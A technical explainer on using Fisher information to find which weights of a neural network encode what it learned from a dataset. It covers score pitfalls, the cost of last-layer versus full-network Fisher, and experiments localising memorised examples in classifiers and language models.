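The emphasis on errors is useful for finding mislabelled examples, rare exceptions, or the weights that further training on new data would move first, but it is misleading when the question is what the model has already learned. Suppose a language model has memorised a phone number and gives each digit a probability of 0.999, while it gives a comma elsewhere a probability of only 0.3. If the features are equally active, the comma's weights score 490,000 times as high as the digits' weights under the empirical Fisher. Under the true Fisher they still score about 210 times as high, so switching to it reduces the problem but does not remove it.

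### Rescaling a feature

A score also depends on the scale of the network's features. Many networks compute their features with ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so multiplying its input by a positive number s multiplies its output by s. If we multiply the weights and bias that produce one feature by s, and divide the weights leaving it by s, every logit stays the same, and so do the network's predictions and errors. But the score contains the squared feature, so it becomes s² times as large.

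In the worked example with dataset A, the two features were 2 and 0.5, and their weights to class 1 had empirical scores of 0.36 and 0.0225. Multiplying the second feature by 10 raises its weight's score to 2.25, above the first weight's, without changing what the network has learned.

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, 2017) use this kind of rescaling to argue against the idea that networks generalise better when small changes to their weights barely raise the loss. They prove that rescaling changes the gradient and second derivatives of a ReLU network's loss, and can make the same network look arbitrarily sensitive to changes in its weights. The same problem arises in a language model with no ReLU just before its last layer if a normalisation layer there has an adjustable multiplier for each feature, because changing the multiplier has the same effect.

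The problem comes from reading single entries of the Fisher matrix. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) reviews work showing that rescaling the weights leaves measures of sensitivity unchanged if the matrix is converted along with them. The contrast score is also unaffected, because s² multiplies both its numerator and its denominator. The plain difference between two datasets' scores does change, as does a minimum raw score.

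For a single dataset, multiplying the score by the square of the weight solves the problem:

(w ÷ s)² × (s² × score) = w² × score

If the weight in the example was 0.4, the product of the squared weight and its Fisher information was 0.16 × 0.0225, or 0.0036. After the rescaling, the weight is 0.04 and the product is 0.0016 × 2.25, still 0.0036. With the true Fisher, half the product is the predicted KL divergence from setting the weight to zero. Li and colleagues give the same formula as a standard score for pruning. *Relative Flatness and Generalization* (Petzka, Kamp and colleagues, 2020) measures a whole layer's sensitivity in a similar way, by combining second derivatives with the size of the layer's weights.

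Berman, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Pruning for Neural Architectures using Fisher Information Distances*, tested how much a weight's size adds to its Fisher score. They multiplied the size by the square root of the true Fisher score, which gives the same ranking as multiplying the squared size by the score. They pruned two kinds of network, each trained on handwritten digits and on small photographs, with five random seeds. In all four combinations of network and dataset, their family of combined scores did better than either weight size or the Fisher score alone. In three of the four, the Fisher score alone did worse than removing the smallest weights first. A network can be very sensitive to a weight that is so close to zero that deleting it hardly matters. The networks were small and the pruning covered nearly all their layers, but the result is a good reason not to treat a raw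 Fisher ranking as a list of the weights whose removal would do the most damage.

In the last layer, adding 5 to every class's weight for the same feature changes the product of Fisher score and squared weight, even though the predictions and the Fisher scores stay the same. Subtracting each feature's average weight across the classes before squaring prevents this. Even then, the product measures the effect of moving a weight to a reference value, which may not be the value the weight would have had without the dataset.

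### The missing counterfactual

Nothing in the formula for the score refers to training, so anyone with a model and some data can compute it, even if the model never saw that data.

*Task2Vec* (Achille, Maji and colleagues, 2019) used a network already trained on ImageNet, kept its internal layers fixed, and trained only a new last layer for each of many other image tasks. It then computed Fisher scores for the internal layers and averaged them within each filter, a group of weights that detects one pattern. The resulting lists of numbers were close together for similar tasks, such as bird classification tasks from two different datasets. The scores therefore carried information about the new tasks, even though training on those tasks had not changed any of the scored weights. High scores showed which existing weights were useful for classifying birds, but they could not show that the bird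 photographs had shaped those weights.

For a given model, the true Fisher depends on the dataset only through its inputs, not its labels, as Achille and colleagues point out in their work on information in the weights. Two datasets with the same photographs but different labels therefore give every weight the same true score, although a model would learn different things from training on them.

An untrained network has Fisher scores too. With ten classes and roughly equal predictions, p_c(1 − p_c) is about 0.09. After training, when the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.99, it falls to 0.0099 for that class. If the feature stays the same size, the score for that class therefore falls to about a ninth of its starting value as the network learns.

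A comparison dataset deals with part of the problem by excluding weights that matter for everything, such as those for common punctuation. *Stable Multimodal Graph Unlearning via Feature-Dimension Aware Quantile Selection* (2026), which removes data from models of networks of linked items, computes importance on both the data to forget and the data to keep, in order to find weights specialised for the former. *Task2Vec* divides each task's score by the sum of two tasks' scores, which is the contrast score applied to filters. But the comparison doesn't show what the model was trained on. A model that has never trained on chess or law will still have weights with a high contrast score for chess, because some of its features respond more to chess texts than to legal ones.

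Comparing scores before and after training on the dataset comes closer to locating what the model learned from it, provided someone saved the earlier model. The comparison lets us exclude weights that already scored high. But a change in score is a change in sensitivity, and learning can lower a score as well as raise it, as the ten-class example shows. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* similarly treats a large shift in the scores after unlearning as evidence that the model's structure changed, not as proof that the knowledge is gone. If the training also included other data, those data may have caused the change in scores.

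The most direct remedy is to train a second model without the dataset and compare the two. This requires the rest of the original training data and another training run. Both runs should start from the same random weights and use the data in the same order as far as possible, because otherwise the weights will also differ for reasons unrelated to the missing dataset. Experiments that plant known content in a model can provide this comparison at a smaller scale.

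### Information in the weights

The strongest theoretical argument for using Fisher information to measure what a network has learned comes from Achille and colleagues. They argue that the more exact a weight has to be for the network to perform well, the more information it takes to write down. They define the information in the weights through a trade-off between the network's loss when its weights are noisy and the length of those weights' description.

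The description length depends on what one assumes about the weights before seeing the data. Achille and colleagues stress that this choice is arbitrary. If the assumed distribution is a bell curve centred on zero with spread λ, and the noise also follows a bell curve, the Fisher information appears in the answer. Keeping only the diagonal of the matrix, their formula gives each weight

information ≈ ½ [log(1 + r) − r ÷ (1 + r) + w² ÷ λ²], with r = 2λ²F ÷ β

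where F is the weight's Fisher score and β sets the price of description length relative to loss. The formula uses the Fisher in place of the exact curvature, which Achille and colleagues justify when the network predicts almost all its training examples correctly. A higher score always means more information, but with diminishing returns because of the logarithm. The size of the weight counts as well. This gives a reason to call the score a measure of information, which is more than most uses of it have, though what it measures is still the precision needed to perform well on the data.

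Achille and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on different numbers of classes from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The sum of the Fisher scores over the network was higher after training on more classes. They take this as a sign that the measure tracks the content of the dataset. Another explanation is that more classes make the problem harder and leave the model less certain. *Task2Vec* found that the total size of its Fisher scores rose with a task's test error, which fits that explanation equally well. Networks trained with smaller batches also had much lower total Fisher information after 30 passes through the same data.

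Measuring how much the weights reveal about the dataset requires Shannon information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In a toy problem where a model estimates the average of 100 numbers, Achille and colleagues put the Shannon information between the weights and the dataset at about 4 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The Fisher-based measure gave between 4,000 and 5,000 nats, even with the assumed distribution that made it smallest. The size of a Fisher measure is therefore a very poor estimate of how much a model has learned from a dataset.

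They connect the two kinds of information with an approximation that assumes, among other things, that the Fisher matrix barely changes when the dataset does. The Fisher matrix appears in it multiplied on both sides by the rate at which the final weights move as the dataset changes. For a single weight, the corresponding quantity is

(change in the weight caused by the data)² × score

Multiplying a weight's score by the square of the change the dataset caused in it can reverse a Fisher ranking. A weight with a score of 100 that moves by 0.001 gets a product of 0.0001, while a weight with a score of 1 that moves by 0.1 gets 0.01, a hundred times more. If the dataset didn't move a weight, its product is zero, whatever its score. Rescaling a feature doesn't change the product, and neither does adding the same constant to all of the feature's weights in both models. With the true Fisher, half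 the product is the predicted KL divergence from returning that one weight to the value it would have had without the data. The product is therefore much closer to the origin claim than the score alone.

Achille and colleagues illustrate the idea with a small image network trained on the digits 2 to 9. They then trained it twice from that point to tell 0 from 1, using the same random seed but replacing one image in the second training set. The two runs ended close together compared with the distance over which the loss would change noticeably, which suggests that the network had not memorised the replaced image. They needed the second run to draw that conclusion, because the Fisher scores of either model would have been high or low for reasons unrelated to that image.

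## Why the last layer is cheaper, and when it is not

Researchers who compute Fisher information for the last layer alone usually say they do so to save computation and memory. They rarely claim to have found that the network's knowledge is stored there. The method requires computing the gradients, storing the result and, for some uses but not for ranking weights, inverting the Fisher matrix.

### Computing the gradients

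Computing a gradient usually takes a forward pass, which turns the input into predictions, and a backward pass, which carries the error back through the layers. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. The last layer's gradient doesn't need a backward pass because it is the product of the features and the error vector, which the forward pass already gives.

The true scores for the whole layer come from one matrix product:

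true scores = SᵀQ ÷ N

N is the number of examples, and S and Q each have a row for each example. S has a column for each class and contains the values of p_c(1 − p_c), while Q has a column for each feature and contains the squared features. Filling S with squared errors instead gives the empirical scores. Either way, the product takes as many multiplications as computing the logits. For ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, that is about 2 million per image, while the whole forward pass takes about 4 billion. For the language model Llama-3.1-8B, it is 525 million per token, or about 7% of the forward pass.

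Park, Park and Lee (2025), in *Active Learning for Continual Learning*, prove the formula for the true score and point out that it takes less computation than the general method. The general method needs a separate backward pass for every class because it averages over every label the model might have predicted. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, this takes about as much computation as 2,000 forward passes per image. The last-layer formula gives the same average from a single forward pass.

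Scoring every layer of a small network is practical. In the comparison for ICLR Blogposts, computing exact scores lengthened training by more than half with all the photographs, and by less than a tenth with 500 of them. If time is the only problem, scoring every layer on fewer examples may solve it.

Much of the extra time comes from handling examples one at a time, which better software can avoid. *Efficient Per-Example Gradient Computations* (Goodfellow, 2015) shows that one backward pass over a batch already produces the values needed to compute the size of each example's gradient. For a fully connected layer, the squared size is the sum of the example's squared inputs times the sum of its squared gradients at the layer's outputs. In a network with layers of width p, the extra work grows with p instead of p². But this method adds up over all the weights to give one number per example,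 so it can find influential examples but can't rank weights.

A score for each weight requires summing over the examples instead. *BackPACK* (Dangel, Kunstner and Hennig, 2019) extends PyTorch to do this during an ordinary backward pass, without building each example's gradient separately. Its first release did not support residual networks, such as ResNet-50, or batch normalisation, which adjusts each image's features using the other images in the batch, so that no image has a gradient of its own. Li and colleagues note that the extension still does not support layer normalisation, a standard component of language models, and that many researchers therefore keep looping over single examples.

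In a language model, a text's gradient is a sum over its positions, and this sum is taken before squaring, as *Normalization Layer Per-Example Gradients are Sufficient to Predict Gradient Noise Scale* (2024) explains. Goodfellow's shortcut therefore has to compare every position with every other, so its memory use grows with the square of the text's length. Treating each token as a separate example would avoid this, but in the inner layers the error on one token also flows back to earlier positions, so each token would need its own backward pass. In the last layer, each position contributes only its own error times its own features, so token-by-token scores require no extra computation.

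For Llama-3.1-8B, computing last-layer scores takes about as much arithmetic as 1.07 forward passes. For the inner layers, averaging exactly over the 128,256 possible tokens is infeasible. A rougher alternative is to compute one gradient per text, using the real tokens or a single sampled set, which takes about as much arithmetic as three forward passes. Using the last layer instead saves only about two thirds of that.

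The saving in memory may matter more. A backward pass needs the intermediate results of every layer, while a forward pass can discard them as it goes. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026), which traces a model's behaviour to its training examples, says that storing a separate gradient for each example in a batch takes a prohibitive amount of memory. At two bytes per number, each gradient for a model with 8 billion parameters takes 16 GB, as much as the model itself.

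The computational advantage of using only the last layer disappears when a language model also uses that layer's matrix to embed input tokens, because computing the input embedding's part of the gradient requires a backward pass through the entire network.

### Storing and inverting the matrix

The storage saved by using only the last layer depends on the model and on how much of the Fisher matrix is kept. The table compares the last layers of three models, excluding biases and assuming four bytes per number. ResNet-20 is a small classifier with 64 final features, used here with the ten classes of CIFAR-10. ResNet-50 has 2,048 features and the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 features and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. Kronecker factors are a compromise that stores one matrix for the features and one for the classes or tokens.

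| | ResNet-20 | ResNet-50 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All parameters | 0.27 million | 25.6 million | 8.0 billion |
| Last-layer weights | 640 | 2.05 million | 525 million |
| Share of the model | 0.2% | 8% | 6.5% |
| Diagonal | 2.6 KB | 8.2 MB | 2.1 GB |
| Kronecker factors | 17 KB | 21 MB | 66 GB |
| Full matrix | 1.6 MB | 17 TB | 1.1 million TB |

In ResNet-20, the last layer is small enough that a laptop can store and invert its full Fisher matrix, including every interaction between weights. Restricting the calculation to the last layer helps most in this case, because the full matrix for all 270,000 of the network's parameters would take about 290 GB, which is impractical. In ResNet-50, the full matrix for the last layer alone has about 4 trillion entries. Its diagonal is easy to store, but so is the whole network's, at about 100 MB.

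The last layer of Llama-3.1-8B has about 20 times as many weights as the whole of ResNet-50, and it isn't unusually large. *CSV-Decode* (2025), a paper on speeding up text generation, gives a range for output layers from about 128,000 by 4,000 to 256,000 by 8,000, and the largest would have about 2 billion weights. For Llama-3.1-8B, limiting the Fisher diagonal to the last layer reduces it from 32 GB to 2.1 GB. A contrast score needs two such diagonals, one for each dataset.

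The error vectors also take up a lot of memory. A million tokens would produce 128 billion error values, so the program should add each batch's contribution to the scores and then discard the errors. It should save the features, which take up about 8 GB for a million tokens at two bytes per number. The true score, the empirical score or the scores for part of the data can then be computed without running the rest of the model again.

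Inverting a full matrix takes work that grows with the cube of the number of weights. *Laplace Redux* (Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues, 2021) points out that for a diagonal matrix the work grows only in proportion to the number of weights, because each entry is inverted separately. With Kronecker factors, it's enough to invert the two small factor matrices. For ResNet-50's last layer, inverting the factors takes around 10 billion operations, while inverting the full matrix takes nearly 10 quintillion.

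The full last-layer matrix can't be inverted, because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax output. Methods that need an inverse add a small constant to the diagonal first.

### Methods that use only the last layer

One method that needs the inverse is BAIT, which Ash, Krishnamurthy and colleagues developed in *Gone Fishing* (2021) for active learning, where a developer has many unlabelled examples and can pay for labels on only a few. BAIT tries to select a batch whose Fisher matrix covers the directions that matter for the whole pool. It multiplies the inverse of the batch's Fisher matrix by the pool's Fisher matrix and minimises the trace, or diagonal sum, of the product. Ash and colleagues limit the calculation to the last layer because even one example's Fisher matrix for a whole network is extremely large.

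Even with only the last layer, BAIT needs some algebra to be practical. With k classes, each example changes the last-layer Fisher matrix in at most k directions, so a standard identity lets BAIT update the inverse by inverting only a k-by-k matrix. For a network with 128 features and ten classes, that matrix is 10 by 10 instead of 1,280 by 1,280. BAIT did as well as or better than the best competing method over a range of image and tabular tasks.

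The full last-layer matrix requires much more time and memory as the number of classes grows. To choose examples for a model that learns one task after another, Park and colleagues replaced this matrix with its diagonal, which they call a Fisher information embedding. On CIFAR-10 split into tasks, BAIT, which uses the full matrix, took 462 times as long as their method and used 85 times as much memory. On datasets with 100 and 200 classes, BAIT ran out of memory. This is expected, since a single copy of the matrix would take 42 GB with 512 features and 200 classes.

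The diagonal version also led to higher final accuracy than BAIT in all eight CIFAR-10 settings, by 0.1 to 13.4 percentage points. This shows that last-layer diagonal scores are useful for choosing data, but not that the diagonal is as informative as the full matrix, since the newer method also used stored examples from earlier tasks and BAIT did not.

Laplace approximations make the same restriction to measure uncertainty. A Laplace approximation puts a bell curve around the trained weights, narrow in directions where the loss rises steeply and wide where it hardly changes. The spread of predictions under that curve indicates how uncertain they are. The curve's width comes from the inverse of the curvature matrix, whose size grows with the square of the number of parameters. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) gives this growth as the reason for using only the last layer.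 *CLAPS* (2025) applies a last-layer Laplace approximation to models that predict a number, and keeps the learned features fixed for efficiency.

For these purposes, using only the last layer seems to sacrifice little performance. *Mixtures of Laplace Approximations for Improved Post-Hoc Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2021) cites several studies in which last-layer versions were competitive with those covering every layer. Daxberger and colleagues found that applying the approximation to the last layer of an already trained network usually worked better than applying it to all the weights. The last-layer version also increased the memory needed for one image classifier only from 11 to 12 MB, while an ensemble of five networks took 55 MB.

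The choice of matrix still depended on the size of the layer. Tests on five realistic datasets used the full last-layer matrix for four and Kronecker factors for the fifth, a satellite-image task with 62 classes. With the network's 1,024 features, the full matrix for that task would have had about 4 billion entries.

None of these results is evidence about where a network stores what it has learned. Every prediction passes through the last layer, so its weights can provide a lot of information about uncertainty even if the relevant knowledge is in the layers below.

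### The convexity argument

Some of these methods also have a theoretical reason for choosing the last layer. Much of the classical theory of Fisher information in active learning assumes a convex loss, which has no separate valleys for training to get stuck in. The loss of a whole neural network isn't convex. Ash and colleagues write that the last layer can guide the choice of examples if its features come to approximate a convex model. Park and colleagues use the same claim as a premise but leave out the condition.

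With the features held fixed, training the last layer is softmax regression. The curvature matrix of its loss is the true Fisher, as Daxberger and colleagues also note in other terms. The curvature in any direction is an average of squares, which can't be negative, so the loss is exactly convex. The assumption that the features stay fixed is less certain, because they change constantly during training. This is why BAIT recomputes its matrix after every round of labelling.

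Convexity doesn't guarantee a single best set of weights, either. Adding the same vector to every class's weights leaves the loss unchanged. If the features separate the training classes perfectly, the loss keeps falling as the weights grow and never reaches a minimum. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights that most training includes, removes both problems. With fixed features and weight decay, training the last layer on the same data should end at the same weights from any random start.

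Scoring a finished model doesn't depend on any of this, because the score is only a derivative at the current weights. Convexity is more useful for the missing comparison with a model that never saw the dataset. Someone with the original training data could record the features once, then train the last layer twice, with and without the dataset. For ResNet-50 and the 1.28 million ImageNet training images, the features take up about 10 GB, and each run trains only 2 million weights. Multiplying each weight's squared change by its Fisher score would give the quantity that came closest to the origin claim.

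This comparison takes far less compute than retraining the network, but it leaves out whatever the network learned in its earlier layers. The dataset helped shape the features those layers produce, and both runs use the same features.

### Cheaper ways to cover every layer

The case for using only the last layer is weaker if scores for the whole network can be computed with little compute. Kronecker factoring is the usual way to reduce computation for methods that need more than the diagonal. Daxberger and colleagues compared three versions of the Laplace approximation on a small network that classifies pictures of clothing. The second-to-last column shows how well the model's uncertainty separated familiar images from unfamiliar ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The last column shows prediction time.

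| Matrix | Accuracy | Detecting unfamiliar images | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal | 89.4% | 0.832 | 29.5 |
| Kronecker factors | 89.9% | 0.836 | 30.6 |
| Full | 89.8% | 0.876 | 62.8 |

Kronecker factors took barely longer than the diagonal and about half as long as the full matrix. They were no less accurate than the full matrix, but somewhat worse at detecting unfamiliar images. Across their wider set of experiments, Daxberger and colleagues found the diagonal significantly worse and advise against it.

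The saving depends on the shape of the layer. Kronecker factors work well when both sides are of moderate length, but a very long side needs an enormous table. For the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the table for the tokens has 16 billion entries, and the two factors together take 31 times as much memory as the diagonal. The small add-on matrices used to fine-tune language models can have the same problem. An add-on of 4,096 by 8 has 32,768 weights, but the table for its long side has nearly 17 million entries. *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that an earlier Laplace method for such add-ons had to compress its Kronecker factors further because they used too much memory. *Bayesian Fine-tuning in Projected Subspaces* (2026) trains only small square matrices, so the factors take only slightly more memory than the diagonal.

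Kronecker factors don't help rank single weights, because they use the shortcut that ranked the wrong weight first when datasets A and B were pooled.

Reusing Adam's running average of squared gradients takes even less computation, because training has already computed it for every layer. *A Survey on Epistemic (Model) Uncertainty in Supervised Learning* (2021) mentions an earlier method, L2M, that built a Laplace approximation from the same average. In every setting Li and colleagues tested, loading the stored average took less than a second. The table shows how long the empirical Fisher took in four of those settings, and the average accuracy or benchmark score with each method. The baselines are plain averaging of the models, random choices of weights, and training without a penalty.

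| Use | Time for the Fisher | Fisher | Adam's average | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging eight language models | 8.1 hours | 53.6 | 58.0 | 48.5 |
| Deleting 75% of a classifier's weights | 2.5 seconds | 64.8 | 63.9 | 58.8 |
| Choosing which weights to fine-tune | 12 minutes | 82.4 | 82.3 | 73.2 |
| Learning ten photograph tasks in turn | 21 minutes | 76.0 | 75.3 | 61.8 |

Adam's average probably has no real advantage for merging, although it scored higher with the final checkpoints. When Li and colleagues merged the best checkpoint of each model instead, the Fisher scored 59.0 and Adam's average 55.1. Adam's average also clearly failed on ten tasks with shuffled digits, where the model had to work out both which task an image came from and which digit it showed. Accuracy was 29.6% with Adam's average, compared with 48.3% with the Fisher and 46.7% with no penalty.

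Adam's average can help with localisation only if the final stage of training used nothing but the dataset. Li and colleagues tested something close to this when they fine-tuned the language model BERT separately on 22 datasets and used each run's average to describe its dataset. The descriptions predicted which dataset would be most useful to train on before another about as well as Fisher scores, which had taken over 14 hours to compute. But the researchers compared whole groups of weights, and nobody checked whether the two methods picked out the same individual weights. Developers also seldom publish Adam's averages with their models, so this option is unavailable for most downloaded models.

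### When cost is a good reason

Using only the last layer is easiest to justify on computational grounds when a method needs the full Fisher matrix or its inverse and the layer has at most tens of thousands of weights. For larger last layers, even this matrix needs a diagonal or factored approximation, which removes part of the reason for using only that layer.

Using the last layer to save memory and compute also makes sense when a language model fits into memory for forward passes but not for backward ones. The same is true for anyone who wants exact true scores for each token, or who plans to score many datasets with the same model and can reuse its recorded features. In these cases, the calculations would be infeasible elsewhere in the network.

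Saving computation and storage is a weak reason to use only the last layer for a plain diagonal Fisher ranking in an image classifier. With a few hundred examples, you can score every layer of a network like ResNet-50 in minutes, and the results fit on any laptop. Restricting the ranking to the last layer needs another reason, such as evidence that that layer holds what the network learned from the dataset.

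## Experiments in which the learned content is known

The easiest way to check where a network stores something is to choose in advance what it must store. Researchers usually do this by adding training examples with random labels. The network can't predict a random label from the picture, so if it gives that label, it must have memorised the example. But we still have to find out which weights are responsible.

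### A classifier that memorised random images

Bernstein and colleagues trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 together with 500 images of pure noise, about 1% of the training set. They gave each noise image a random class label and roughly the same average and spread of pixel values as real photographs. The trained network predicted the given label for every training image, including the noise.

They then computed the exact true Fisher matrix of each layer, including its off-diagonal entries, and found its eigenvectors. Each eigenvector is a direction in which many weights change at once in fixed proportions, and its eigenvalue measures how sensitive the predictions are to a step in that direction. A layer has as many eigenvectors as weights, all at right angles to one another. The matrix has no off-diagonal entries when it is expressed in terms of its eigenvectors, so ranking eigenvectors instead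 of single weights accounts for the interactions that single-weight scores leave out.

Projecting a layer onto its top k eigenvectors means keeping the part of its weights that lies along the k most sensitive directions and discarding the rest:

projected weights = (u₁·w) u₁ + (u₂·w) u₂ + … + (u_k·w) u_k

Here w is the list of the layer's weights, each u is an eigenvector of length 1, and the dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the results.

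In the earlier worked example, the projection preserves the weights' effect on dataset A and removes most of their effect on dataset B. The features of A are (2, 0.5), which is also the only direction that matters for the two weights of class 1 on that dataset. If both weights equal 1, projecting them onto this direction changes them to about (1.18, 0.29). The logit on A stays at 2.5, while the logit on B, where the features are (0.2, 3), falls from 3.2 to 1.12.

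Bernstein and colleagues expected the top directions to leave out memorised content, because a single example barely affects the average. If a direction has a sensitivity of 1 on one image out of 50,000 and none on the others, a direction with a sensitivity of only 0.01 on every image has an average 500 times as large. On a mixed dataset, high Fisher values should therefore mark what the examples have in common, and the traces of single memorised examples should be near the bottom.

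This is roughly what happened in the first layer, where ResNet-20 normally has 432 weights. With about 45 directions kept, accuracy was close to its maximum on both training and test photographs, but the network still gave fewer than 30% of the noise images their trained labels, compared with 10% expected from guessing.

In the last layer, accuracy on all three groups of images rose together as the number of directions k grew, so no choice of k separated them. About 30 of the 640 directions (5%) held nearly all the information the layer used for its predictions. Bernstein and colleagues conclude that the network's representations of noise and photographs have merged by this point. A noise image labeled "cat" probably reaches the last layer with features much like those of a real cat, so the same weights would classify both.

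If that explanation is right, most last-layer weights would score about the same on the noise as on photographs of the same classes, because similar features and similar errors give similar Fisher scores. The contrast score would then single out few weights. However, Bernstein and colleagues did not calculate contrast scores, and small differences between the noise and the photographs could still show up in some weights.

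### Wrong labels and shared directions

In the experiment with 10% wrong labels, every mislabelled photograph also has a correct label, so the researchers could check whether removing the memorised label restored the correct one. It often did, and with only the top directions of the first layer, the network gave the true labels of mislabelled photographs at a rate well above chance, whether or not the Fisher calculation included those photographs.

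Deeper in the network, the choice of data for the Fisher mattered more, as the result from the third-to-last layer showed. It also mattered more when Bernstein and colleagues ranked directions from all the layers together, ignoring interactions between layers. The top directions favoured the true labels when the Fisher came from correctly labelled images alone, but this separation broke down with a sample of the whole training set. This is a problem for anyone searching for unknown memorised examples, because they would need to know already which ones to leave out.

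To find out which images were behind each direction, they calculated a participation ratio:

participation ratio = (sum of contributions)² ÷ (n × sum of squared contributions)

An image's contribution is its sensitivity to the direction. The ratio is 1 if all n images contribute equally and 1/n if only one contributes. In the first layer of the network trained with noise images, the ratio fell about tenfold from the top directions to the bottom ones. Real photographs contributed most to the top directions, and noise images contributed most to the bottom ones. In the network trained with wrong labels, correctly and incorrectly labelled photographs contributed in the same proportion from top to bottom. A wrong label doesn't change the image the first layer receives, and the true Fisher doesn't use the dataset's labels, so there may be little to distinguish the two groups.

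Memorised examples don't have directions to themselves, either. When the researchers removed the nine most sensitive directions of a single noise image, accuracy on test photographs fell only from 84.3% to 83.4%, but accuracy on the noise images as a group fell from 100% to 75.6%. The model evidently recognises different noise images partly in the same way. Removing nine directions of a mislabelled photograph, however, had almost no effect on the other mislabelled photographs, which kept 99.8% of their wrong labels.

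### Memorised tasks in a small transformer

Bernstein and colleagues also tried the projection on a transformer. Each input was a series of number pairs produced by a hidden linear rule, and the network had to infer the rule from the earlier pairs to complete the last one. When the training data used only a small set of rules, the network first learned to handle rules outside the set, then lost some of this ability as it memorised the rules in the set.

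The network had three blocks, each with an attention layer, which moves information between positions, and an MLP, a pair of ordinary layers that processes each position separately. Keeping only the top Fisher directions of the second block's MLP made the network worse on the memorised rules and better on new ones. This recovered about half of the difference between the final network and the best one from earlier in training. Doing the same to any other layer made performance worse on both kinds of rule, and the method gave no way to predict which layer would be the exception.

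### When a linear layer does hold the memory

A last layer can store memorised examples if its features let it. Bernstein and colleagues show this with a linear model that has r informative features and d "barcode" features, random numbers that carry no information about the answer but help to tell one training example from another. Some training labels have the wrong sign. The model fits part of this error by giving weight to barcodes that happen to match it. Deleting the barcode weights afterwards reduces the expected squared error on new, correctly labelled data by

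label noise variance × d ÷ (n − r − d − 1)

where n is the number of training examples. With ten informative features and 100 barcodes, the factor multiplying the noise variance is 0.11 for 1,000 examples and 1.12 for 200. Memorising through barcodes does much more harm when data are scarce.

In this model, everything the network memorised is in one linear layer, and deleting the right columns removes it, but the columns are hard to tell apart. If an informative feature varies too little, the strongest directions in a finite sample mix it with barcodes, and cutting the weaker directions then loses useful information too. The formula also assumes that the features stay fixed while the linear layer learns, but in ResNet-20 the earlier layers train at the same time and can memorise too.

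These experiments are the closest available check on a Fisher search of the last layer, but they used the true Fisher and combinations of weights, whereas many implementations rank single weights by the empirical score. The memorised content was noise, wrong labels or artificial rules. Two ordinary datasets, such as medical papers and news, differ in vocabulary and subject, so the last layer may well separate them better than it separates a real cat from noise labelled "cat". Bernstein and colleagues also warn that the pattern across layers could change in larger models.

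### Memorised text and loss curvature

The projection method comes from work on larger models. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, studied the MLPs of OLMo-2, a language model with public training data. They counted a passage as memorised if the model, given 64 tokens of it, reproduced the next 48 exactly. They approximated the true Fisher with K-FAC, using about 20 million tokens.

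Earlier studies found that the loss is sharply curved around individual memorised examples, which suggests looking for memorised content in the most sensitive directions. Merullo and colleagues argue that when the curvature is averaged over many examples, memorised content lies in the less sensitive directions, because directions specific to a single passage mostly contribute little to the average.

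Their measurements are consistent with this. At the input to the MLP in layer 22 of the 7-billion-parameter model, memorised text activated the bottom half of the directions 23% more strongly than other text did, while other text activated the top tenth 26% more strongly than memorised text did. Both kinds of text still activated every part of the range.

As a further check, they removed low-curvature directions from three layers about three quarters of the way through the model. Exact recitation of memorised passages fell from 99.9% to 3.4%. Other abilities declined by very different amounts, as the table shows.

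| Type of task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Recalling facts | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The effect on fact recall fell between the effects on reasoning and recitation, and accuracy dropped more for rare facts than for common ones. Accuracy at naming the person who runs a company fell by 78%, while accuracy on some common relations, such as a country's largest city, hardly changed. If a model mainly learns rare facts from a dataset, the directions with the highest average Fisher information may be the wrong place to look for them. Merullo and colleagues caution that arithmetic may depend on precise calculation in rarely used directions rather than on memory.

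They also trained a vision transformer, an image classifier built from transformer blocks, on data in which 10% of the labels were wrong. Removing low-curvature directions worked best when applied to the MLPs of both the first and last of its twelve blocks. The model then gave 3.5% of the mislabelled training images their wrong labels, down from 81.6%, and gave 66.5% their true labels. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%.

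The last block's MLP is close to the output, so memorised content can clearly be found late in a network. But that MLP still computes features, which a later layer turns into class scores. Merullo and colleagues chose which layers to edit by trying different ones on examples they knew the model had memorised, although the curvature calculation itself needs no such examples.

### The dispute over which layers memorise

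The idea that memorised examples are stored near the output comes mostly from studies of image classifiers. In 2021, Baldock and colleagues looked for the earliest layer from which a simple comparison with other examples gives the network's final answer. For mislabelled images, that layer was among the last few. The same year, Stephenson and colleagues found that networks memorised wrong labels abruptly in late layers, and that resetting those layers to an earlier stage of training reversed the memorisation.

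The view is still current. *Adaptive Label Error Detection* (2026) supports it on the grounds that gradients tend to shrink as they pass back through the network, so late layers respond more to each example and overfit more easily. But the same shrinking would also raise the Fisher scores of late layers whether or not they store more, so comparing raw scores between layers can't show which layers store more.

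Maini, Mozer and colleagues tested the idea directly on image classifiers trained with 10% of the labels wrong, in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023). The mislabelled images produced gradients about as large in total as those from the correctly labelled images, which were nine times as numerous. This was true throughout the network, and the last layer did not stand out. The gradients of the two groups also pointed in nearly opposite directions, so they largely cancelled in the overall gradient.

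In their most informative test, they reset one layer to its random starting weights and retrained it on only the correctly labelled images, with the rest of the network frozen. For most layers, including the last few, the network again gave nearly all the mislabelled images their wrong labels. The retraining had not included the wrong labels, so the other layers must have contained enough information to produce them.

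The test is informative only if the wrong labels come back. If they don't, the layer may have been essential, or the retraining may have found a different solution that doesn't reproduce them. For one layer of a network trained on handwritten digits, accuracy on the wrong labels rose above 70% during retraining and then fell below 10%.

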